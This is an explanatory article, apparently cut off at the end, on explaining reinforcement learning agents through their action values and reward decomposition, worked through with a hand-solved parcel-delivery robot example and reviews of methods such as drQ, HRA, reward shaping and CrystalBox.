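# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by their value functions: methods, problems and proposed fixes

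## What an action value says and why it is offered as a reason

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a heating system or the software that steers a robot. It is not told which action is right. After each action, it receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result, and then acts again in the new situation. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total reward. Many agents now use neural networks, and even their designers may be unable to tell why such an agent chose one action over another.

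Explainable reinforcement learning tries to answer that question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the growth of interest in it to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which began with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and widened to other tasks. One family of explanations shows people the agent's *action values*, which are easy to obtain but also easy to misread. The value of an action is a forecast of the total reward to come if the agent takes it.

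### States, rewards and a robot with a parcel

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The rule can be deterministic or involve chance.

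Take a robot that carries a parcel through a building. It has three places where it must choose or act, and its designer has set these rewards:

| Where the robot is | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | return to base | +5 (task) | the episode ends |
| Start | forward | 0 | the junction |
| Junction | short | −4 (hazard: a wet floor) and +10 (task: delivery) | the episode ends |
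| Junction | long | 0 | the corridor |
| Corridor | deliver | +10 (task) | the episode ends |

An episode is one run from the start to an end point. The designer distinguishes two kinds of reward here, task and hazard, but an ordinary learning algorithm receives only their sum, so "short" gives a reward of 6.

What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

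$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates both extremes with a row of three squares and a goal worth 1 at the far end. With γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent on the middle square has no reason to head straight for the goal, because it can move away, turn round and still collect the same total. With γ = 0.9, it takes the shortest path.

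The designer's choice of γ can decide what the agent does. If the robot goes forward, takes the long way and delivers, it collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10. The 10 arrives two steps late, so the return is 10γ². At γ = 0.9 this is 8.1, more than the 5 for going back to base. If γ is below about 0.71, the return is less than 5 and the robot should turn round at once, even though the building and the rewards have not changed.

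### State values, action values and the Bellman equation

A return belongs to one particular run. A value is an average over runs. The *state value* of s under policy π is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The *action value* is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have picked there, and follows π from the next state on:

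$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid \text{the agent takes } a \text{ in } s\,]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over everything left to chance in the environment and the policy. The subscript π on the Q is easy to overlook, and people who display action values usually leave it out, but it matters because an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards.

The *advantage*, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much expected return the agent gains or loses by taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The advantages in a state average to zero when each action is weighted by its probability under $\pi$.

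Nobody needs to add up endless sums to find these numbers, because values in neighbouring states constrain each other. The value of an action equals the reward it brings straight away plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This is the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy, whose values carry a star, it takes the form

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1},a')\,\big]$$

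where the maximum means that the agent will do the best thing available in the next state too. Several policies may tie for best, but they all share the same values.

In the robot's building nothing happens by chance, so one can solve the equation by hand, starting from the end. With γ = 0.9:

- In the corridor, Q(deliver) = 10.
- At the junction, Q(long) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Q(short) = −4 + 10 = 6. The better of the two is 9.
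- At the start, Q(forward) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and Q(return to base) = 5.

The state value of the start is therefore 8.1. "Forward" has an advantage of 0 and "return to base" has an advantage of −3.1. A *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest action value. Here it goes forward, takes the long way, and then delivers. Acting greedily on Q* is optimal over the whole run because Q* already includes later rewards.

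Reward and value are both numbers attached to actions, and beginners confuse them. *AI Unplugged* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which each student walks through a grid, acting out one run of a learning agent, turns over a whiteboard to see the actual reward, and then updates a shared table of action values. It reports that students remember to pick the highest number in the table but often mistake that number for a reward from the environment. In the robot's case the mistake would be large, because "forward" has a value of 8.1 but a reward of 0.

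### How an agent comes by its values

Working backwards like this requires knowing the rewards and transitions in advance. Most agents do not know them and must estimate values from experience. The simplest way is to run the policy many times and average the returns, but individual returns vary a lot and the agent has to wait for each run to end. Temporal-difference methods update an estimate after every step, moving it part of the way towards a target made of the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state.

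*Q-learning* is the best-known version. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent computes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where η is the learning rate. Murphy works through a run on the row of three squares, with every entry at zero to begin with, η = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first episode the agent blunders about and reaches the goal, and only the last step gets a value, 1. In the second episode the step before it gets 0.9. The first square has to wait until the third episode for its 0.81. Value seeps backwards from the reward, roughly one step per visit. The robot's table would fill up in the same order, with 8.1 for "forward" appearing only after the entries for the corridor and the junction were in place.

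An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one, so during training the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. *SARSA* uses the same update as Q-learning but replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next (the name stands for state, action, reward, state, action). Its values therefore describe the agent as it behaves in training, including its random actions. Q-learning tries to estimate the values of the best policy, even while the agent is behaving differently. Two robots exploring the same corridors could therefore have different values for "forward", both correct, because the values are forecasts under different policies.

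Code that implements these updates also needs a signal that an episode has ended. End states have a value of 0 by definition, and without that signal the program would add an estimate of future rewards that cannot occur.

A table can hold action values for three places in a building, but not for every possible camera image. *Deep Q-networks* replace the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between its output and the Q-learning target. The same network produces the target, so each correction also moves the target. To reduce this problem, the method computes targets with a second, frozen copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. It also stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up runs of similar consecutive steps. The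 resulting agents outscored people on various Atari games, and deep Q-networks became a common subject for explanation research.

*Actor–critic* methods train two components. The actor is a policy that maps states directly to actions, and the *critic* is a learned value function whose estimates are used to improve the actor during training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together. After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic.

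### Kinds of explanation

People can ask several kinds of question about the robot. The answer to "Why did it go forward just now?" is a *one-step explanation*, which accounts for a single action in a single state and which much of the literature calls a local explanation. "Why forward and not back to base?" is a contrastive question, and going back to base is the *contrast action*. In an example that Milani and colleagues take from earlier work, the answer to such a question is that one action has an 85% chance of completing the task and the alternative has a 38% chance. A contrastive answer can also be a one-step explanation, and with action values it nearly always is, because the values of all the actions in a state can be compared directly. "How does this robot usually get parcels delivered?" is about the whole policy, and a good answer might be a set of typical runs or a decision tree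 that imitates the agent.

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explanation from interpretability, which many authors treat as the same thing. An explanation gives reasons why a phenomenon occurred. Interpretability is the degree to which the explanation lets a person predict what the system will do. An explanation can therefore be complete without being interpretable. For example, the full list of a neural network's weights determines every action it will take, and in that sense explains them all, but a person cannot predict the next action by reading the list.

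This gives a fair test for action values. Suppose a supervisor sees the robot leave the start, and a display shows action values of 8.1 for moving forward and 5 for returning to base. She now knows why a greedy robot moved forward, but she cannot tell from the display whether it is about to cross the wet floor.

### Why the numbers look like reasons

For an agent that acts greedily on its action values, "it went forward because forward had the higher value" is literally true, because the program compared the two values and took the larger. Few explanations of neural networks describe the mechanism so directly. For instance, a decision tree trained to imitate the agent may disagree with it in some states, and Milani and colleagues point out that the explanation then describes the approximation rather than the original policy. The agent also already computes its action values, and they share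 a common unit, so one subtraction shows how much higher it valued the chosen action than an alternative.

The claim is weaker for agents with an actor and a critic. The critic's values helped shape the policy during training, but the agent doesn't use them to choose the action being explained. The actor and critic should usually agree, but nothing in the design forces the actor to take the action its critic rates highest. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible after-the-fact explanations can raise people's trust without grounds if they are not tied to how the agent decides. They were discussing generated text, but the same objection seems to apply to presenting a critic's values as the actor's reasons.

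Few explanations show values directly, by the count in Saulières's review of more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Among methods that explain single actions, 54 works identify features of the current state that influenced the choice, for example by highlighting parts of an image. Another 31 describe the outcomes the agent expects, and ten of those do so in terms of reward. Eight of the ten use reward decomposition, which splits the reward, and with it the action value, into named kinds such as task and hazard. By comparison, 88 works build or extract a readable policy.

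The count understates the reliance on action values, because other methods use them internally. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks short clips to summarise an agent's behaviour, ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest action value, on the idea that a state is important when a wrong action there leads to a much worse outcome. Some image-highlighting methods look for pixels that change the action value when blurred or masked. Several decision-tree methods store action values in the leaves. Anything wrong or unclear in the values carries over to all of these methods. Newer systems also rely on action values. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses a large language model to answer people's questions about an agent, estimates how much each state variable contributes to the action value and decomposes the value to show expected outcomes.

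The robot's first choice already shows the difficulty. At the start, going back to base gives an immediate reward of 5, while "forward" gives 0. Immediate rewards alone would favour turning round, so the only reason to go forward is that the robot will later choose the long way at the junction and then deliver. Suppose a technician changed the robot's behaviour at the junction so that it always crossed the wet floor. The robot's starting position, its two actions and their immediate rewards would stay the same, but the true value of "forward" would fall because it depends on the rewards that come later.

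People also cannot work back from the number to the future it summarizes. A building in which "forward" led to a single room with a reward of 9 would also give 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, with no junction, no wet floor and no corridor. The agent can act well without telling these cases apart, because it needs only the number to choose an action, but a person deciding whether to stop the robot needs to know which case it is in.

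Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hierarchical Goals Contextualize Local Reward Decomposition Explanations* that value-based explanations are hard to interpret because they reflect the expected return of a policy the reader does not know. It was already textbook knowledge that values depend on a policy, but they complained that people who used values as explanations had not spelled out what followed from this.

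## Splitting action values by kind of reward

The action value of 8.1 combines all the gains and losses the robot expects. Reward decomposition recovers some of the detail by giving each action separate forecasts for task reward and hazard reward. For "forward", these are 8.1 and 0. Hazard rewards are never positive, so the 0 means that the robot does not expect to cross the wet floor, which the supervisor could not have learned from the total.

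In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues applied the idea to programs that leave some decisions to reinforcement learning, and had programmers annotate the code with named reward types. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned it into a general procedure for agents that learn action values. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) cites their work as an example of reward decomposition. The procedure has four steps:

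1. The designer names the reward types and rewrites the reward function so that it returns one number per type. The numbers must add up to the original reward.
2. The agent learns a *component value* $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type c, which is the discounted sum of type-c reward to expect after taking a in s.
3. To answer "why this action and not that one?", the program subtracts the contrast action's component values from those of the chosen action, type by type.
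4. If there are many types, the program shortens the list to the differences that are enough to account for the preference.

Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that component values add up to the action value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But the proof requires every component to predict rewards under the same policy, and some learning rules don't meet that condition.

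### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules, which share one formula. After taking action a in state s, receiving $r_c$ of each type and arriving in s′, the agent computes for every type

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\,\big]$$

The rules differ only in which next action a′ goes into the formula. The table gives the values each rule would learn for the robot's "forward" action at γ = 0.9. The drSARSA values are for a robot that picks an action at random a tenth of the time.

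| Rule | Next action a′ | Task | Hazard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | best for type c alone | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| drSARSA | the one the agent takes next, exploration included | 8.145 | −0.18 | 7.965 |
| drQ | best for the sum of all types | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) of van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) updates each reward component using the action that is best for that component. At the junction, the short way is best for task reward (10 against 9) and the long way is best for hazard (0 against −4). HRA therefore forecasts a quick delivery over a dry floor, although no route offers both. The robot still chooses correctly at the junction, where the sums are 9 for "long" and 6 for "short". But if returning to base gave a reward of 8.5, the robot would go forward for a forecast of 9 and collect only 8.1. HRA's sums are generally too high because it assigns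 each type of reward its own best future, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad however long the training.

HRA's designers knew this, but they wanted faster learning rather than explanations. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* describes HRA's target as "generally not consistent", meaning that acting greedily on it may not be optimal. The designers accepted this because the separate values were much easier to learn, and their agent scored above human level on the game Ms. Pac-Man.

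The idea behind drSARSA goes back to Russell and Zimdars (2003). *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes several subagents, each with its own reward function, that report action values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. The paper shows that the agent as a whole reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns with SARSA, but not if each uses Q-learning. The drawback for explanation is that SARSA's values depend on how the agent explores. A robot that acts at random a tenth of the time, choosing evenly between two actions, takes the short way on 5% of its visits to the junction. Its hazard value for "forward" is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 × (−4) = −0.18, even if someone then switches exploration off and the robot never touches the wet floor again. Exploring less during training does not solve the problem, because an explanation also needs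 accurate values for the actions the agent does not prefer, and the agent learns those only by trying them.

Decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ, adds up the components for each action in s′, finds the action with the highest total, and uses that action to update the component for every reward type. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from a 2004 algorithm for teams of agents. Summing its updates over all types gives exactly the ordinary Q-learning update, so the total converges to the optimal action value, as it does in ordinary Q-learning. Proving that each component converges is harder because the greedy action keeps changing early in training, and every change moves the targets of all the components. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that after a finite number of updates the rule becomes a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the remaining error, and that the components converge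 to their correct values.

By their theorem, every $Q_c(s,a)$ converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and the agent updates every state–action pair infinitely often. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, which means the rates must shrink, but not too fast.

The theorem refers to a single optimal policy, but when several policies are optimal, the components can depend on which one the robot follows. If the penalty for the wet floor were 1 instead of 4, both routes from the junction would be worth 9. "Forward" would be worth 8.1 either way, but its correct components would be either 8.1 and 0, if the robot then takes the long way, or 9 and −0.9, if it takes the short way.

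The neural-network version, drDQN, works like a deep Q-network with a separate output for each type of reward. It picks the next action, a′, that has the highest total value in the frozen target network. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) notes, in a comparison with HRA, that RD², a 2020 method for learning from several sources of reward, chooses its next action in the same way. The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks.

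### From differences to a short list

The *reward difference explanation* for preferring action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state s is the list of numbers

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

one for each type, usually drawn as a bar chart. For the robot at the junction, comparing the long way with the short way gives −1 for task and +4 for hazard. The robot gives up 1 unit of task reward, the price of delivering a step later, to avoid 4 units of hazard. The differences add up to 3, the gap between the two action values.

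A dozen bars are harder to read than two, so the *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only a small set of positive differences and a small set of negative ones. Suppose five reward types give differences of +6, +3, +1, −4 and −3.

- The *disadvantage* d is the total size of the negative differences: 4 + 3 = 7.
- The positive set is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is more than d. The 6 alone is too small, but 6 + 3 = 9 is enough, so the set is {6, 3} and the +1 drops out.
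- The *just-insufficient advantage* v is what remains of the positive set without its smallest member: 9 − 3 = 6.
- The negative set is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is more than v. The 4 alone is too small, while 4 + 3 = 7 is enough, so the set is {4, 3}.

The negative set shows why everything in the positive set is necessary. Without the +3, the advantage of 6 would be smaller than the combined drawbacks of 7. A program can find the positive set by adding positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum passes d. If several sets of the same size qualify, it chooses the one with the largest sum.

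Here the short list leaves out only one of the five bars. It leaves out more when one advantage is very large, but then it can mislead. With differences of +20, −4, −4, −4 and −4, the positive set is {20}. Removing its only member leaves v = 0, so a single −4 is enough for the negative set. A reader who sees +20 against −4 might infer a margin of 16, when the real margin is 4. The short list proves which action ranks higher, but a display should print the total difference beside it.

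Two special cases need their own code. If the chosen action has no disadvantage on any reward type, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, although the formula, read literally, requires one positive difference because an empty sum is not more than 0. If v equals d, as with differences of +7, +1 and −7, no negative set satisfies the condition.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had looked for a smallest sufficient set a decade earlier, in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. In a factored process, the designer describes each state by a set of variables. They build each explanation from terms, where a term is a reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent expects to collect it. Their program adds terms until the recommended action beats every alternative even if each omitted term takes its worst possible reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues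 instead use the negative differences the agent predicted, and point out that the stricter definition of Khan and colleagues gives longer explanations.

The lists were nevertheless short in the tests by Khan and colleagues. In a model that advises students on courses and has at most four terms, 134 of 182 states needed one term and the other 48 needed two. In a model that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, none of the 382 states needed more than six of the 19 terms. Close decisions needed more terms. In the course model, the second-best action was worth on average 46% of the best in states that needed one term, and 81% in states that needed two. Students who saw the advice often asked why it was better than the courses they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for the student's choice, which comes close to a reward difference explanation.

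### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the procedure on two small tasks. One, Cliffworld, is a grid with cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster (−20 in the text of the paper, −2 in the caption to its map) and two treasures (+1 and +15). Stepping onto a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode, but picking up gold does not. The grid is small enough to compute the true component values, so the researchers could measure the error in the learned ones.

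The network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best policy, with component values that were almost exactly right. HRA's agent instead got stuck in the cell directly below the larger treasure, where it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out, and it collected neither the treasure nor the gold. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for all four actions, but it also predicted a gold reward for the three that did not end the episode. The gold component was computed as if the agent would go on to fetch the gold, and the treasure component as if it would step up to the treasure. Both were still possible after moving into the wall, so that action had a higher total value than moving up to the treasure.

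The bar chart made it possible to diagnose the problem correctly here, which was that the forecast was false. Someone who read the gold bar as an accurate forecast would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the gold. Cliffworld is weaker evidence against drSARSA, whose charts looked much like drQ's. The networks in this task were also equivalent to tables, because the input marked only the agent's cell, so the good accuracy is close to what the theorem predicts.

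Lunar Lander is a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided its reward into a crash penalty, a landing bonus, fuel penalties for the main and side engines, and *shaping rewards*, which a designer adds to guide learning. The shaping rewards were for a stable angle, leg contact, closeness to the pad and low speed. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land. The HRA agent learned to crash, and its bars showed that it preferred to leave the engines off to avoid penalties for fuel use, speed and tilting.

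The successful agents gave a surprising result. Crashing should have been their main concern near the pad, but the minimal explanation for firing the main engine there consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty and the landing bonus hardly mattered, and the same was true at other decision points. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the shaping rewards dominated the real objective. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in a different kind of agent and suspected that it relied too heavily on shaping.

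### What a shaping bar can mean

That conclusion depends on how the designer built the shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one form of shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a *potential* Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and pays a shaping reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

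on each step from s to s′. Consider what this adds to the return of a run that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$ after discounting, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The cancelling continues down the line and leaves

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

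When end states have a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Neither the first action nor anything the agent does later appears in it. The shaping component of the action value is therefore −Φ(s) for every action in s, under every policy:

$$Q_\pi^{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

If the robot's start, junction and corridor have potentials of 4, 6 and 8, "forward" falls from 8.1 to 4.1 and "return to base" from 5 to 1. The difference is still 3.1, but the levels now depend on potentials that the designer chose for convenience. A fall in the displayed value from one state to the next may therefore reflect a rise in the potential, with no change in the robot's prospects. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives an intuitive reason why such shaping is harmless. A Q-learning agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as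 an agent without them whose Q-values start Φ(s) higher.

In a reward difference explanation, then, the bar for exact potential-based shaping should be zero. Small departures from the recipe are enough to change that:

| Shaping for the robot | "Forward" | "Return to base" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| γ left out, so the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −2.68 | −4 | +1.32 |
| a potential of 10 for the delivered state | 3.29 | −4 | +7.29 |

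*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains the last row. Each step removes the potential added by the step before, but nothing removes the potential added by the final step. The middle row follows from an identity in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), which splits the shaping reward into plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a small per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). A designer who rewards only plain progress omits the per-step term, and the shaping reward that remains after cancellation depends on the agent's route. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, while many current systems revise their shaping during training.

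A clearly non-zero shaping bar therefore means either that the learned values are wrong or that the shaping is not potential-based. The bar explains nothing in the first case, but in the second it can show a real reason for the agent's choice, which the designer may not have intended. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A Pac-Man agent rewarded for winning and for eating food won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. With an added reward for surviving each step, it won 12.9% because it dodged the ghost instead of eating, and a tall "survival" bar would have correctly explained that behavior.

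The plangym software library's version of the Lunar Lander simulator stores a variable called "prev_shaping", which suggests that it rewards the change in potential since the last step. This reward probably omits the discount factor γ, which is set in the learning algorithm and would not normally be available to a packaged simulator. At γ = 0.99, the omission leaves 1% of the potential uncancelled on each step, and for a craft that hovers far from the pad the discounted total can approach the full potential. Some of the preference for getting close quickly may therefore be real. The rest may be learning error, and the case study does not separate the two.

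The study did find serious errors in HRA's values. Some reward types that give only penalties, such as the one for speed, had huge positive forecasts. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them. But a positive value for speed can be correct. Under potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the speed, the component's true value equals the speed. Moderate positive forecasts were therefore correct if the simulator rewarded the lander whenever it slowed down. If it gave only penalties, the shaping was not potential-based.

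Shaping can also strongly affect training without being a reason for any particular choice the trained agent makes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used exact potential-based shaping to train agents to cross a grid with a strip of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance didn't speed up learning, and it more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. With either potential, the shaping bar would be zero if the values were correct for a fixed policy.

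### Choosing the reward types

Milani and colleagues point out that the explanation's designer decides what counts as a type of reward before the agent starts to learn. No split is uniquely correct, and van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. For Lunar Lander, the Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* has four types, with crashing and landing in one and all shaping in another. Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight types, and MacGlashan and colleagues used nine because they gave each leg its own.

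The choice of reward types can change the explanation even when it does not change the agent. Suppose the designer had merged the types behind +3 and −3 in the earlier example, where the differences were +6, +3, +1, −4 and −3. The bars would then be +6, +1, −4 and 0. The action would still win by 3, but the minimal explanation would shrink to +6 against −4, and the zero bar would hide any trade-off between the merged types. Because a type that mixes rewards and penalties can hide a trade-off in this way, readers need separate bars for risk and speed to see whether an agent accepts one in exchange for the other.

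Some methods help designers split the reward. *TalkToAgent* has a language model read the reward function's code, identify the meaningful parts and rewrite the function to return them separately. This saves work, but it can only find distinctions that the code already makes. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) instead learns a decomposition in which pursuing one part of the reward does not bring in the others. These parts are cleanly separate but unnamed, so a person has to work out what each one stands for before the bars can explain anything.

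Every method in this family also needs a reward that is a sum of components. Each component can be arbitrarily complicated, but a reward that multiplies speed by safety has no separate speed and safety components to report.

### Agents with a separate policy

The drQ rule fits agents that choose actions by comparing action values. MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to actor–critic agents. Their method, SAC-D, gives the critic one output for each reward type and uses the sum of these outputs to improve the actor. The targets use actions drawn from the actor, so all the outputs predict rewards under the same policy. The extra predictions made learning harder. A naive version performed clearly worse than the algorithm without decomposition, and matched it only after two changes to the training procedure.

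Many such agents choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to fire an engine, so there is no short list of contrast actions. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a reward type's *influence* by removing it from the sum and measuring how much this changes the direction in which the critic would push the action. A type can have a very large component value and almost no influence if the agent will collect the same reward whatever it does, and exact potential-based shaping is the extreme case of this.

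All these methods require changes to training, so they don't help someone who has to explain a finished controller. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the controller unchanged and trains a separate neural network to predict its decomposed returns. To collect examples, it runs the controller in a simulator that replays logged network conditions. In some runs the controller chooses every action. In others, CrystalBox forces a different first action and then hands control back, which gives returns for actions the controller would not have taken. The average returns still describe the existing controller, because it chose every action after the first.

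One of the test controllers picks the quality of streamed video, with reward types for picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. It chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, though their histories were very similar. LIME, a common tool that ranks input features by importance, listed mostly the same features for both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would bring a stalling penalty in one situation but not in the other. On held-out network logs, its predictions were more accurate than estimates from sampled simulations for every reward type, both for actions the controller took and for those it didn't. The predictions took less than 10 milliseconds, while sampling took 50 to 250.

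The method needs informative rewards at every step and a simulator that can replay realistic conditions. In a task with a single reward at the end, sampled returns vary much more, so the network would need many more examples. Training the predictor together with the controller made either the controller or the predictions worse, depending on the weighting.

Patel and colleagues also used the predictions to adjust rewards. With a weight of 100 on stalling, expected stalling was the main reason why the video controller lowered the quality in apparently good conditions. After retraining with weights of 25 and 10, such drops were rarer and stalling was less often the reason. Multiplying the stalling bar by a new weight, without retraining, gives a new total that correctly values the old policy under the new rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues warn against reading this total as a prediction of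 what a retrained agent would do. An agent trained on the new rewards may behave differently, and then every component value changes.

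## Finding out which future policy the values assume

Component values depend on how the agent will act later, even if nobody retrains it, but a bar chart of the values doesn't show that behaviour. This is Rietz and colleagues' central objection to value-based explanations, including reward decomposition. An almost unlimited number of policies could have produced the same bars, so to interpret them a reader has to assume something about the policy, usually that it is optimal. Even then, she seldom knows what the optimal policy's values should be in that state, so she has nothing to compare the bars with.

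### A robot between two targets

Rietz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot in a 12-by-12-metre arena. The robot moves a quarter of a metre at a time, north, south, east or west. An episode succeeds once the robot has come within 40 centimetres of each of two targets, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle matters mainly on the way to the left target. The state has ten numbers: the coordinates of the robot, the obstacle and the two targets, and a flag for each target that switches from 0 to 1 when the robot visits it.

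The robot receives two types of reward. The navigation reward penalizes the robot for its distance from each unvisited target and adds a constant penalty for every step. The obstacle reward is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to the obstacle. The robot learned with drQ, which updates every component under the same greedy policy, until its running success rate reached 100%.

With the robot in the exact centre of the arena and neither target visited, the values slightly favoured east over west, and the obstacle values were very small. Perhaps the robot was heading for the right target, so the obstacle did not matter yet. But it might also take one step east, turn round and drive left, which would make the small obstacle values puzzling. An observer deciding whether to stop the robot cannot tell from the bars which will happen. Discounting complicates this further, because the robot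 must eventually visit the left target. If it goes right first, it may still incur a penalty near the obstacle, but many steps later, when the penalty counts for less.

Next, the researchers edited the state to mark the right-hand target as visited. The robot had not moved, but the obstacle values were noticeably larger because the only remaining target was on the obstacle's side. The robot chose south, and the bars did not show why south was better than north or west.

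The clearest result came from a second agent, in which a higher-level policy gives the robot an intermediate target. In two states that differed only in the location of that target, the obstacle value of a step east was about ten times larger when the obstacle lay between the robot and its target. The step leads to the same spot in both states. The immediate obstacle penalty depends only on where the robot ends up, so it is also the same, and the whole difference comes from what the robot does afterwards.

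Each comparison changed an input to the policy, either a flag or a target, so strictly speaking the robot was in a different state each time, and a correct value function should give different values. This is difficult for an observer, who sees the same robot in the same place and may not know about the flag or the target. The evidence comes from reading a few charts from one small task, but others can repeat the analysis with the trained agent and plotting scripts in frietz58's repository for *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*.

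### Four robots that all go forward

The objection is easier to check with the delivery robot, whose building is small enough to work out every number by hand. The table gives the value of "forward" at the start for each of four versions of the robot, with γ = 0.9. All four prefer "forward" because returning to base is worth only 5.

| What the robot does at the junction | Task | Hazard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
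| takes the long way | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| takes the short way, and has not learned that the wet floor carries a penalty | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| takes the short way, and has learned about the penalty | 9 | −3.6 | 5.4 |
| takes the long way nine times in ten and the short way otherwise | 8.19 | −0.36 | 7.83 |

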